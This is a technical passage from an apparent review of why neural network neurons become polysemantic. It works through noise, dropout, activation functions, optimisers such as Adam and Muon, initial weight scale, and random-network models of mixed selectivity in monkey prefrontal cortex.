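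$$\frac{\kappa\,\sigma^4 \sum_k W_{jk}^4}{\big(\sigma^2 |W_j|^2\big)^2} = \kappa\,\rho_j$$

For example, if the noise on each neuron is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, then $\kappa = -2$. If feature $j$ sits on one neuron with weight 1, its readout fluctuates by $\pm\sigma$. If it has four weights of ½, the fluctuation ranges from $-2\sigma$ to $2\sigma$ and has an excess kurtosis of $-0.5$. Both readouts have variance $\sigma^2$, but only the one spread over four neurons can be off by more than $\sigma$.

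The output ReLU turns this difference in tails into a difference in loss. Suppose the readout has a bias of $-\sigma$, and consider a feature that is absent from the input. The correct output is zero, so only noise above $\sigma$ causes an error. The expected squared error, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$, is:

| Noise on each neuron | $\kappa$ | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over very many |
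|---|---|---|---|
| $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ | −2 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Normal | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Double exponential | 3 | 0.122 | 0.075 |

The last column is the same for every kind of noise because a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal. Noise with negative excess kurtosis favours putting the feature on one neuron, noise with positive excess kurtosis favours spreading it out, and normal noise makes no difference.

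The result for $\pm\sigma$ noise doesn't depend on the exact bias. With symmetric noise and a negative bias, the error is a convex function of the squared fluctuation. For a given variance, it is therefore smallest when the squared fluctuation is constant, as it is for $\pm\sigma$ noise on one neuron. Without bias or overlap, however, the error is $\sigma^2/2$ for every symmetric distribution. Training would normally produce a negative bias here, since on an input with one active feature out of 256, a negative bias reduces the error in 255 readouts and increases it in one.

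### Why the collisions persist

Once noise has concentrated each feature on one neuron, two features can share a neuron by chance, as they do under a sparsity penalty. But noise doesn't keep them together in quite the same way.

Under the L1 penalty, giving a feature a small weight $\varepsilon$ on a free neuron always increased the loss at first. With $\pm\sigma$ noise, the same step lowers $\rho_j$ from 1 to about $1 - 2\varepsilon^2$, and the error from noise rises at most in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. If the two features never occur together, there is still no force to separate them. If they do, whether they separate depends on whether the noise outweighs the errors they cause each other, and frequent co-occurrence can separate them from the first step.

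Unlike the L1 penalty, noise can also make sharing slightly better than separation. For example, suppose the input to the autoencoder without biases contains only feature 1. If feature 2 has its own neuron, noise on that neuron adds an expected error of $\sigma^2/2$ to feature 2's readout. If feature 2 instead has weight $-1$ on feature 1's neuron, its readout is $-1$ plus a little noise, so the ReLU sets it to zero. Which features pair up may still be random, but the pairing would be useful and so not entirely incidental.

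Later summaries describe the noise result in general terms. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls incidental polysemanticity a "stable attractor" that performance does not strictly require. Shi and colleagues say the original work established the mechanism in stylised settings.

### Noise on the input

A year earlier, Bricken and colleagues (2023) had found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that noise could make a network's activity sparse without any penalty. They added normally distributed noise to the input of an autoencoder with one hidden layer and trained it to reconstruct the clean input. Normal noise has no excess kurtosis, so the argument about tails does not apply. Here the neuron axes are special because each hidden neuron has its own ReLU.

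A ReLU neuron blocks noise when its input is well below the threshold and passes it on when the neuron is active. At the threshold, the ReLU removes only the negative half of the noise, so the neuron's average output is about 0.4 noise standard deviations instead of zero. Two standard deviations below the threshold, the average is less than 0.01. The loss is therefore lower if neurons are normally far below the threshold and jump far above it when they should be active. Larger incoming weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

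The noise also favours neurons with different incoming weights, each specialised to its own part of the data, because two active neurons with similar incoming weights receive similar noise and their errors can add up.

Bricken and colleagues tested this with 10,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They first used another trained network to convert each photograph into a list of 256 numbers. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active on each image. Every neuron still fired for some images, whereas L1 penalties often leave many neurons that never fire. When they trained on raw pixels, many neurons learned edge detectors like those in biological vision. Activity stayed sparse even after they removed the noise.

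It has been suggested that training with noise might remove polysemanticity, whereas *What Causes Polysemanticity?* lists noise as a cause. As with L1 penalties, making neurons activate rarely does not guarantee that each responds to only one thing. A neuron that is active on only 1% of images could still respond to dogs in half of them and aeroplanes in the other half.

### Dropout and redundancy

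Dropout sets each neuron's output to zero with probability $D$, choosing a new random set of neurons at each training step. If only one neuron represents a feature, the network loses that feature with probability $D$. If $r$ neurons each represent it, the network loses it only when all $r$ drop out at once, which has probability $D^r$. At $D = 0.2$, the network loses a feature 20% of the time with one neuron, 4% with two and 0.8% with three.

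With $r$ copies of each of $n$ features in a layer of $m$ neurons, the average neuron holds $rn/m$ copies. A layer with 256 neurons can fit one copy of each of 256 features without sharing, but with three copies of each, its neurons would hold three features on average. On this account, dropout leads to polysemanticity by multiplying the number of neurons the features need. This resembles the shortage explanation, except that the shortage begins at $m < rn$ instead of $m < n$. With $m \geq rn$, every feature could have $r$ neurons to itself.

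But simple copying isn't the only kind of redundancy, and it may not be the best. Take the tied autoencoder again, without an L1 penalty, and suppose that the surviving neurons are scaled up by $1/(1-D)$ to keep the average activation the same. If only feature $i$ is active and its encoding has length 1, dropout gives its readout a variance of

$$\frac{D}{1-D}\,\rho_i$$

This is the same $\rho$ as before, but here a concentrated encoding is bad for the readout. Spreading the encoding out also has a drawback, because dropping a neuron disrupts the cancellation that keeps perpendicular encodings from interfering. The table below compares the total expected squared error of two arrangements, with 256 features and $D = 0.2$. In the mixed arrangement, every feature has a weight of equal size on every neuron, with signs that make the encodings perpendicular.

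| Neurons | Arrangement | Error in the active feature | Error in the other 255 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | One neuron per feature | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 256 | Every feature on every neuron | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1,024 | Four private neurons per feature | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 1,024 | Every feature on every neuron | 0.0002 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Mixing halves the error, even with four times as many neurons as features. The reduction comes from the output ReLU. Dropout pushes the readouts of absent features up and down equally, and the ReLU removes the downward half. Without the ReLU, the two arrangements would have equal total error at each width. In this model, then, dropout can favour polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons, and even after allowing for copies. Like the earlier calculation about sharing by sign, this one requires hidden neurons that can take negative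 values.

### The evidence from coding theory

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a network with dropout as a noisy communication channel. If each layer can carry an amount of information $C$ and the code has no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction $D$ of what is left, so about $C(1-D)^L$ remains after $L$ layers. With an error-correcting code, the network could repair the damage at each layer and carry about $C(1-D)$ through all of them. For ten layers at $D = 0.2$, about 80% of $C$ would remain with the error-correcting code and about 11% without redundancy.

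Error-correcting codes often store combinations of the data they protect. For example, if three neurons hold $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, a decoder can recover both features when any one neuron drops out, provided it knows which one. The third neuron is polysemantic even though there are more neurons than features. Marshall and Kirchner's proof meets the decoder's condition by using a code in which no neuron normally outputs zero, so a zero always means that a neuron has dropped out.

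To look for redundancy in a trained network, Marshall and Kirchner built an autoencoder around ResNet-18, an image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the data) at several dropout rates. They then measured how the variance of each layer's activations was divided among independent directions. In a redundant code, a few directions account for most of the variance, so the variance falls off quickly from one direction to the next. They fitted this fall with a power law, in which the variance of the $i$-th largest direction is proportional to $i^\alpha$. A more negative $\alpha$ means more redundancy.

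Higher dropout generally produced a more negative $\alpha$. In the middle and late layers, the variance also began to fall off in a step, which Marshall and Kirchner interpret as a sign of error correction. In a separate test, they trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout, and the information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer.

This is reasonable evidence that dropout makes networks redundant, but only weak evidence that it makes their *neurons* polysemantic. The variances that Marshall and Kirchner measured stay the same if all the activations are rotated together. A layer with two neurons dedicated to each feature can therefore have the same $\alpha$ as a rotated version in which every neuron responds to every feature. Telling the two apart would require counting the features each neuron responds to.

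The idea has nevertheless become a standard alternative to the explanation that polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* lists it as one hypothesis, and *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) repeats it as background for a method that detects unfamiliar inputs to specialised language models.

### Fewer features on more neurons

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout *reduces* superposition, which at first seems to contradict the redundancy account. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activity. From these shares they computed a number of "effective features":

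$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four latents are equally active, the number of effective features, $F$, is 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons, which exceeds 1 when the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

One measure of superposition had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount in toy models with known features. By this measure, networks trained with dropout had systematically fewer effective features. The suggested explanation is that dropout acts like a limit on capacity, so the network represents fewer features.

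The two findings are compatible if polysemanticity and superposition can move in opposite directions. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 100 features without dropout, each on its own neuron. With dropout, it might represent only 50 features, each on four neurons. Superposition would fall from 1 to 0.5, while the average number of features per neuron would rise from one to two. Bereska and colleagues also distinguish the two, and say that redundant encoding under dropout can produce polysemanticity without superposition. But their measure is a ratio for a whole layer, so it cannot show whether individual neurons came to represent more features.

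Redundancy also reduces the number of features the network represents. This complicates any experiment that increases dropout and counts polysemantic neurons, because fewer features would reduce polysemanticity while more neurons per feature would increase it. The count alone would show only the net effect.

### Noise without dropout

Many developers now pretrain large language models without dropout, so noise in those models would have to come from somewhere else. One source is rounding, because computers store activations with limited precision. If the rounding steps are all the same size, the error is roughly uniform, with an excess kurtosis of $-1.2$. By the earlier calculation, this slightly favours single neurons.

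Networks usually train with floating-point numbers, though, whose rounding error grows with the size of the number. Noise proportional to the activation acts like mild dropout and favours spreading features out. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the error is at most about 0.4% of the activation. This adds tens of thousands of times less variance to a readout than 20% dropout does, so rounding at this precision is unlikely to matter much. Coarser formats would have a larger effect.

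Training on small random batches of data is another source of noise, but it disturbs the weight updates instead of the activations, so neither calculation covers it. It might even separate features by pushing the weights out of the shallow local minima that an L1 penalty creates when features often occur together.

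## How activation functions and optimisers set the axes

A layer can have enough neurons for its features, with no interference between the features, and still have no monosemantic neurons. This happens when the encodings are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neuron axes. Training doesn't discourage this arrangement unless something distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. An L1 penalty does this, as do some kinds of noise, but many networks have neither. In those networks, the activation function and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, are more likely to distinguish the axes.

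### Two features at 45 degrees

In the earlier example of polysemanticity without superposition, two features have the encodings $W_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $W_2 = (-0.71, 0.71)$, where 0.71 stands for $1/\sqrt{2}$. The two neurons then have the values

$$h_1 = 0.71\,(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = 0.71\,(x_1 + x_2)$$

so each responds equally strongly to both features. The table shows what the same encodings read back from these neurons for four inputs, both for a linear layer and for a layer with a ReLU on each neuron.

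| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Linear neurons | Read back | Neurons with ReLU | Read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the linear layer, the readout is correct for every input, even when both features are active. Two features on a single neuron would cancel in that case. Shi and colleagues describe this kind of polysemanticity as a property of the coordinate system. If we rotate both encodings back to the neuron axes, the next layer's weights can compensate for the rotation, so the network still computes the same function.

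In a wide layer, the mixing is more thorough. If 256 neurons hold 256 perpendicular encodings in a random orientation, a typical weight has a size of about 1/16. The concentration $\rho$ of an encoding averages $3/(m+2)$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. This is about 0.012, the value for a feature spread equally over 86 neurons. Every neuron responds weakly to all 256 features, whereas after a chance collision under an L1 penalty, a neuron responds strongly to two features and not at all to the rest.

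### What an activation function changes

A ReLU on each neuron loses information in the rotated arrangement. In the table, the inputs $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ produce the same activations after the ReLU, so later layers can't distinguish them. Encodings along the axes don't have this problem, because the features are never negative and pass through the ReLU unchanged. Training therefore favours lining features up with neurons when the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

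For ReLU layers we can go further. Suppose that each feature, on its own, produces a pattern of activations with no negative values. The product of two such patterns is a sum of terms that are all zero or positive, so it is zero only if no neuron is active in both. Perpendicular features in such a layer therefore always have separate neurons. Rotation can explain polysemantic neurons in layers with negative activations, such as linear layers, but it is a poor explanation for the ReLU neurons of an image classifier. (The argument fails if a feature works by lowering activations that a bias or another feature has raised.)

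Experiments on image classifiers are consistent with this. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts matched individual neurons in a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Rotating the layer's axes at random reduced the number significantly, so the neurons were more interpretable than arbitrary directions. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) made the same comparison in layers without an activation function. Rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable neurons in these layers, and increased it in one network, ConvNeXt. These networks also had far fewer interpretable neurons before rotation.

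*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) randomly rotated the representation of a network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of data. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly. SGD has no preferred axes, as a later calculation will show, so the activation function is the likely reason the rotation mattered. The study also found that the neurons of two independently trained networks matched each other less well than those of two random networks, except at the narrowest widths. So the axes may be fixed while the features that training puts on them vary from run to run.

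### Moving the activation function's axes

In an ordinary network, the activation function and the other possible causes all act along the neuron axes, so alignment with those axes doesn't reveal which cause is responsible. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated them by giving the activation function different axes. The usual tanh function squashes the value of each neuron to between −1 and 1. Bird chose another set of perpendicular directions $b_1, \ldots, b_m$ and squashed the activations along those instead:

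$$\sigma(h) = \sum_{k} \tanh(h \cdot b_k)\, b_k$$

If the $b_k$ are the neuron axes, this is ordinary tanh. If the $b_k$ are other directions and the activation function sets the axes, then after training the activations should cluster around the $b_k$ rather than the neuron axes.

Bird tested this on small, fully connected autoencoders that reconstruct images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR. To keep out other sources of special axes, he trained them by gradient descent with momentum, started from normally distributed weights, and used no regularisation or normalisation. In the main experiment, the layer he measured had 24 neurons and no activation function before it. The tanh therefore could not align the activations directly, so any alignment had to come from the weights the encoder had learned.

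The measurement counts the activation vectors that fall inside a cone, here those within about 26 degrees of its centre line. The cone turns through a full circle in the plane of two of the chosen directions, and then does the same for every other pair. If the activations cluster around these directions, the count peaks each time the cone points along one of them.

Before training, the counts were very low, as expected for random directions, because a cone this narrow covers less than a billionth of all directions in 24 dimensions. After training, the counts rose and fell in step with the chosen directions. As a control, Bird repeated the measurement on a network with ten neurons. Turning the cone between random directions gave no signal, and turning it between the neuron axes gave only one small peak.

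This is good evidence that the activation function's axes affect where the representations end up, at least in small autoencoders. But the activations sometimes clustered away from those axes. When Bird replaced the perpendicular directions with $n+1$ evenly spaced ones (here $n$ is the number of neurons), the small networks' activations clustered as far from the new directions as possible, while the larger networks' activations aligned with them. Some large MNIST networks with perpendicular directions also had a few clusters halfway between those directions.

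Bird suggests that these in-between positions might be useful because there are more of them. Ten perpendicular axes give 20 positions along the axes, counting both signs, but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ positions equally far from every axis. A feature in one of those positions has equal weight on every axis, which makes the neurons as polysemantic as possible. An activation function can therefore make some axes special without making the neurons monosemantic.

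The height of the peaks is another reason for caution. In some planes of the 24-neuron network, the cone contained about 90% of the images. Each digit makes up only about a tenth of MNIST, so a direction shared by nearly all the images can't represent one digit. Bird accepts that alignment over a whole dataset suggests but doesn't prove that single directions have single meanings.

### Why gradient descent ignores the axes and Adam does not

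The optimiser can make the neuron axes special even in a layer without an activation function. In the 2022 autoencoder, as mentioned earlier, rotating all the encodings together leaves the output unchanged. If $Q$ is the rotation, $W$ becomes $WQ$, and the gradient $G$ rotates too and becomes $GQ$. Starting from the rotated weights, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$WQ - \eta\, GQ = (W - \eta\, G)\,Q$$

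This is the rotated version of the step from the original weights. The same holds for every later step, so the two training runs remain rotated copies of each other. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) states a closely related result for rotations of the data and shows that it also holds for gradient descent with momentum.

Normally distributed initial weights are just as likely to be $WQ$ as $W$, so gradient descent is equally likely to end with the encodings in any orientation. Without an L1 penalty or some other source of special axes, the features will almost certainly be at an angle to the neurons, as in the example with 256 neurons.

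Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's own recent gradients. On the first step, this moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. A gradient of $(1, 0.1)$ gives a step along $(1, 1)$, 39 degrees away from the gradient. The length of the step also changes if we rotate the weights. A gradient of $(1, 0)$ gives a step of length $\eta$, the learning rate. After a 45-degree rotation, the same gradient becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the step becomes $\eta\,(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 times as long.

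*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives a minimal example. The model's output is the product of two vectors that both start at $(1, 0)$, and the correct output is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent reduces the output from 1 to 0.81, whether or not we first rotate both vectors by 45 degrees. One step of Adam also gives 0.81 from the original start, but about 0.74 from the rotated one. The two starts compute the same function, so the difference comes entirely from how the vectors are oriented relative to the axes. Swapping two neurons or flipping a neuron's sign does not change Adam's result.

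### A test for optimisers

Singh gives a general test for whether an optimiser commutes with rotations. Many optimisers can be understood as taking the step that reduces the loss fastest for a step of a given size, and they differ in how they measure size. Such an optimiser commutes with rotations if rotating a step $M$ never changes its size, so that $\|MQ\| = \|M\|$ for every rotation $Q$.

Gradient descent measures size by the root of the sum of squares, which rotation doesn't change. Muon, a newer optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix, uses the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and rotation doesn't change this either. Adam corresponds roughly to using the largest single entry, which rotation can change. For example, the largest entry of $(1, 0)$ is 1, but after a 45-degree rotation it is 0.71.

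*Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difference in terms of the axes each optimiser uses. Many optimisers rotate the gradient into a set of axes, rescale it along each one, and rotate it back. Adam always uses the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Another optimiser, Shampoo, calculates its axes from past gradients, so its axes rotate when the weights do.

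To test whether this affects what networks learn, Singh ran nine optimisers on a problem with many perfect solutions. The task was to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from about 460 measurements. The model, $UV^T$, stays the same if $U$ and $V$ rotate together. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and scalar-Adam (a version of Adam that divides all gradients by the same number) commute with such rotations. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor do not. Every run in the first group recovered the matrix more accurately than every run in the second. The largest relative error in the first group was 0.313, compared with a smallest error of 0.337 in the second.

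The separation was less clean in other settings, where Shampoo and signum were exceptions. Dependence on the axes also explains only part of Adam's result. Adam's average error was 0.570, compared with 0.201 for scalar-Adam. Singh also tried a version of Adam with one scale for each row of the weights. This version commutes with rotations but still rescales different rows differently, and its error was 0.461. Removing the dependence on the axes therefore closed about 30% of the gap. Singh attributes the rest to the unequal scaling, which gives weak directions larger steps.

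Attention layers in transformers have the same symmetry. An attention head compares two positions in a text using query weights and key weights, and the result depends only on the product of the two. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two networks in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had its queries and keys rotated.

With SGD and scalar-Adam, the networks remained equivalent apart from rounding error. With Adam, they differed after the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as a pair that started with a tiny random difference. By the end of training, the Adam networks' query-key products differed by 56%. With Muon, the networks drifted apart later in training, but no more than pairs that started with a tiny random difference.

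Singh found the same early split in LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a large model by adding the product of two small matrices to its weights. The two copies trained with Adam diverged at the first update, although they ended with similar losses. So Adam can reach different solutions depending on the choice of axes, even when that choice doesn't affect the loss. But Singh measured the rank of the solutions and the distance between them, not the features each neuron responds to. A dependence on the neuron axes doesn't by itself mean that features line up with them.

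### Outliers in the residual stream

Earlier work on language models provides evidence of actual alignment. In a transformer, every layer uses linear maps to read from and add to a shared vector called the *residual stream*. One could rotate the stream, adjust the maps to match, and get the same function, so in theory its coordinates should have no special significance. But Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate's.

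Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had outliers, defined as values with magnitude above 6. They also measured the kurtosis of each activation vector's coordinates, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution and their excess kurtosis is about zero. A large positive value means that a few coordinates dominate. For a single feature whose weights average to zero, the kurtosis before subtracting 3 is $m\rho$, so kurtosis is closely related to the concentration of an encoding. The model's kurtosis was far above the value for a normal distribution in the original coordinates, but almost exactly matched that value after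 a random rotation.

Layer normalisation does not seem to cause the outliers, which remained when Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does not depend on the axes. The standard version does depend on them, because it subtracts the average over the coordinates and rescales each one separately. Rounding error also seems an unlikely cause, because rotating the trained model barely changed its loss.

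They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all the layers shared one rotation, the stream no longer had special axes, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers used to compute. When each layer had a different rotation, the tails almost vanished. The outliers therefore seem to depend on many layers using the same coordinates. All of these models performed about as well as the original, so the outliers are not necessary for good performance. By elimination, the authors provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam.

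Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam. It stayed near zero with SGD with momentum, although training then took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence for this model, but one small model trained on one dataset can't show that the result holds for transformers in general, even though the paper calls it conclusive. The paper also doesn't establish how Adam makes features line up with the axes.

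Later results are consistent with a role for the optimiser but provide weaker evidence. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis in models tuned with Muon than in those tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, but the differences were small, and kurtosis was higher with Muon on at least one other benchmark. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotating the parameter space made Adam perform worse on transformers but hardly affected it on ResNet-50, an image classifier.

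The result for transformers does not necessarily contradict the 2023 finding that rotations did no harm. The 2023 experiments rotated only the coordinates of the residual stream, whereas rotating the parameters of a whole layer can mix weights that belong to different neurons.

### Aligned neurons can still be polysemantic

In a layer with as many neurons as features, every neuron can be monosemantic only if each encoding lies along a neuron axis. With spare neurons, a feature could also have several neurons to itself. But alignment does not guarantee monosemanticity. Lecomte, Thaman and their colleagues found that under an L1 penalty, every encoding ended up on a neuron axis, yet about a quarter of the neurons carried two features when $m = n$.

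Kurtosis can't detect this kind of sharing. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, each feature is encoded on a single neuron, and only one feature is active at a time. Exactly one neuron is then active, so the excess kurtosis is about 251 whether or not that neuron also encodes another feature. We also can't infer much about most of the coordinates from a high value. In the 2023 transformer, no more than about 5% of the coordinates in a typical layer had outliers, so the features on the rest could still have been at arbitrary angles.

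Bird picked out several directions in a CIFAR network that seemed to have a clear meaning, but they raise a similar problem. One responded positively to trucks and cars and negatively to dogs and cats, which Bird interprets as vehicles or metal on one side and homes with pets on the other. This could be a single feature with two ends, or two unrelated features that share a direction with opposite signs, as in a benign collision. The CIFAR labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

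No published study appears to have measured polysemanticity in networks that differ only in their optimiser. The closest work compares other properties of the learned features, such as their quality (*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, 2026). *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that SGD learns features one after another, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. This difference could affect how often features collide, since the order in which they grow may determine which neurons are still free.

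The kurtosis results suggest that switching from Adam to SGD would spread features over more coordinates in linear layers, making those coordinates more polysemantic. The effect might be much smaller in layers with an activation function on each neuron, because that function would still favour the neuron axes.

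## How the initial weights decide which solution is reached

An activation function or an optimiser can favour the neuron axes, but features line up with those axes only if training moves the hidden weights far enough. In some networks training hardly moves them, so the initial random mixing of features across neurons remains. In others the weights move a long way, but several solutions have about the same loss, and the initial weights influence which one training reaches. In both cases, neurons can end up polysemantic even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

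### A random layer that training leaves alone

Before training, almost none of a layer's weights are exactly zero, so every linear neuron responds to every feature. If the neurons have a ReLU and features appear one at a time, each neuron responds to the features for which its weight is positive, about half of them. The chance that it responds to exactly one of $n$ features is $n/2^n$, or about 1% for ten features and 0.002% for twenty. This doesn't depend on the width $m$, so a wider random layer has more neurons, each as polysemantic as before. The chance collisions under an L1 penalty, however, get rarer as the layer widens.

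Later layers can still use such a layer. Suppose two linear neurons have the random weights

$$h_1 = 0.6\,x_1 - 0.4\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.7\,x_2$$

Up to rounding, $0.90\,h_1 + 0.51\,h_2$ equals $x_1$, and $-1.15\,h_1 + 0.77\,h_2$ equals $x_2$. A readout that learns these four coefficients makes no error, so the gradient is zero and training does not push the hidden weights to separate the features. This requires a readout with its own weights, which the tied autoencoders in the earlier sections lack.

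Researchers call training *lazy* if the hidden weights barely move from their random start, and *rich* if training reorganises them around the task. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) credits Chizat and colleagues with introducing lazy training, in which a network with far more parameters than it needs can reach zero training loss exponentially fast while its parameters hardly change.

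A single hidden neuron is enough to show why the size of the initial weights matters. Let its input weight be $w$ and its output weight $a$, so that for an input of 1 it contributes $aw$ to the output. Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight in proportion to the other:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,e, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = w\,e$$

where $e$ is the remaining error. It follows that $w^2 - a^2$ stays constant, which tells us where the weights end up. The table shows how far they move if the neuron's contribution has to rise by 1.

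| Initial $(w, a)$ | Initial contribution | Final $(w, a)$ | Change in the input weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | (10.0015, 0.2) | 0.015% |
| (10, 10) | 100 | (10.05, 10.05) | 0.5% |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 | (1.005, 1.005) | tenfold |

Training is lazy in the first two rows. When the input weight starts large and the output weight starts small, nearly all the learning happens in the output weight, and when both start large, neither changes much. In the last row, both weights start small and must grow tenfold, so their final values depend far more on the error. Similarly, if the input weights of a neuron with many inputs barely change, the neuron keeps its random response to every feature.

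Many earlier studies associated lazy training with very wide layers. According to *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024), Chizat and colleagues argued that the initial scale matters more than the width. Small initial weights usually lead to rich training, but *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) points out that a network with small weights can still train lazily if one layer's weights are much larger than another's.

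### Large and small initial weights on the same task

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) varied the scale of the initial weights in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, from 0.01 at the rich extreme to 3.0 at the lazy extreme. The network classified images of a blurred spot by the spot's horizontal position in task A and its vertical position in task B. An extra input indicated which task applied. The correct answer thus depends on only a few variables, fewer than the hidden layer has neurons.

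The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster than the rich ones. Their hidden weights stayed close to their initial values, while the readout weights changed substantially. Their hidden activity reflected both positions in both tasks, whereas the rich networks largely suppressed the position that was irrelevant to the current task. The rich networks were also more robust to noisy inputs, and they kept their top accuracy when only three of the six main directions of hidden activity remained, while the lazy networks needed eight of nine.

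The individual neurons differed too. With rich training, up to about 60% of the hidden neurons responded in only one of the two tasks, and these mostly followed the position that mattered in that task. With lazy training, the responses were more varied. When Flesch and colleagues switched off the neurons that responded in both tasks, the rich networks performed just as well, but switching off the task-specific neurons cut accuracy to about 70%. In the lazy networks, it made little difference which kind they switched off.

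Even rich training did not erase the effect of the starting weights. About 35% of the active neurons still responded in both tasks, and these were the ones whose weights from the two task inputs had been strongly and positively correlated at the start. The proportions are close to what chance would give. If the two task weights have random signs, both are positive for a quarter of the neurons, both are negative for another quarter, and the signs differ for the remaining half. Neurons with two negative weights are mostly silent. A third of the active neurons should then respond in both tasks and two thirds in one. (This count is crude, since it ignores the input from the image and is not in the paper.)

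The task-specific neurons may not be monosemantic. A neuron that follows horizontal position only in task A depends on both the position and the task, which Flesch and colleagues count as mixed selectivity. It is monosemantic only if "horizontal position when it matters" counts as a single feature. The experiment shows more clearly that a smaller initial scale produces more organised responses from the same architecture on the same task.

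The lazy result also disappeared under an L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights in proportion to their size. With the penalty, a network with a large initial scale learned the same representations as a rich one. Developers often train networks with weight decay, which has a similar effect, so a layer that starts out lazy may not stay lazy through a long training run.

### Random connections as a model of the brain

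Neuroscientists also use random layers, because random connections are a simple way to explain mixed selectivity. In *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017) tested whether random connections alone can explain recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember a sequence of two pictures and then either recognise it or pick out the pictures in order. The three task variables were the type of task and the identity of each picture.

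Of the 90 neurons in the analysis, 77 responded to at least one variable on its own, and 46 responded to a combination of variables in a way that the sum of the separate effects does not explain. Lindsay and colleagues call only the second kind of response "mixed". A neuron that just adds its responses to two unrelated variables would be polysemantic in the sense used here but not mixed in theirs.

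Their model had a group of input neurons for each possible value of each variable. Each input neuron had a 25% chance of connecting to each model cortical neuron, with a random positive weight. The model produced mixed neurons without any learning. But when its settings matched the share of neurons in the real data that responded to single variables, it had too few mixed neurons. It also lacked the mild clustering of preferences found in the real data. Changing the firing threshold or the spread of the weights fixed some of these mismatches, but no setting fixed all of them at once.

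Lindsay and colleagues then added a simple form of Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that are active together get stronger. Each model neuron strengthened the inputs from the few groups that already drove it most, and weakened the rest to keep its total input constant. This made the neurons *more* mixed. The model matched the data best when each neuron strengthened its inputs from three groups for six steps.

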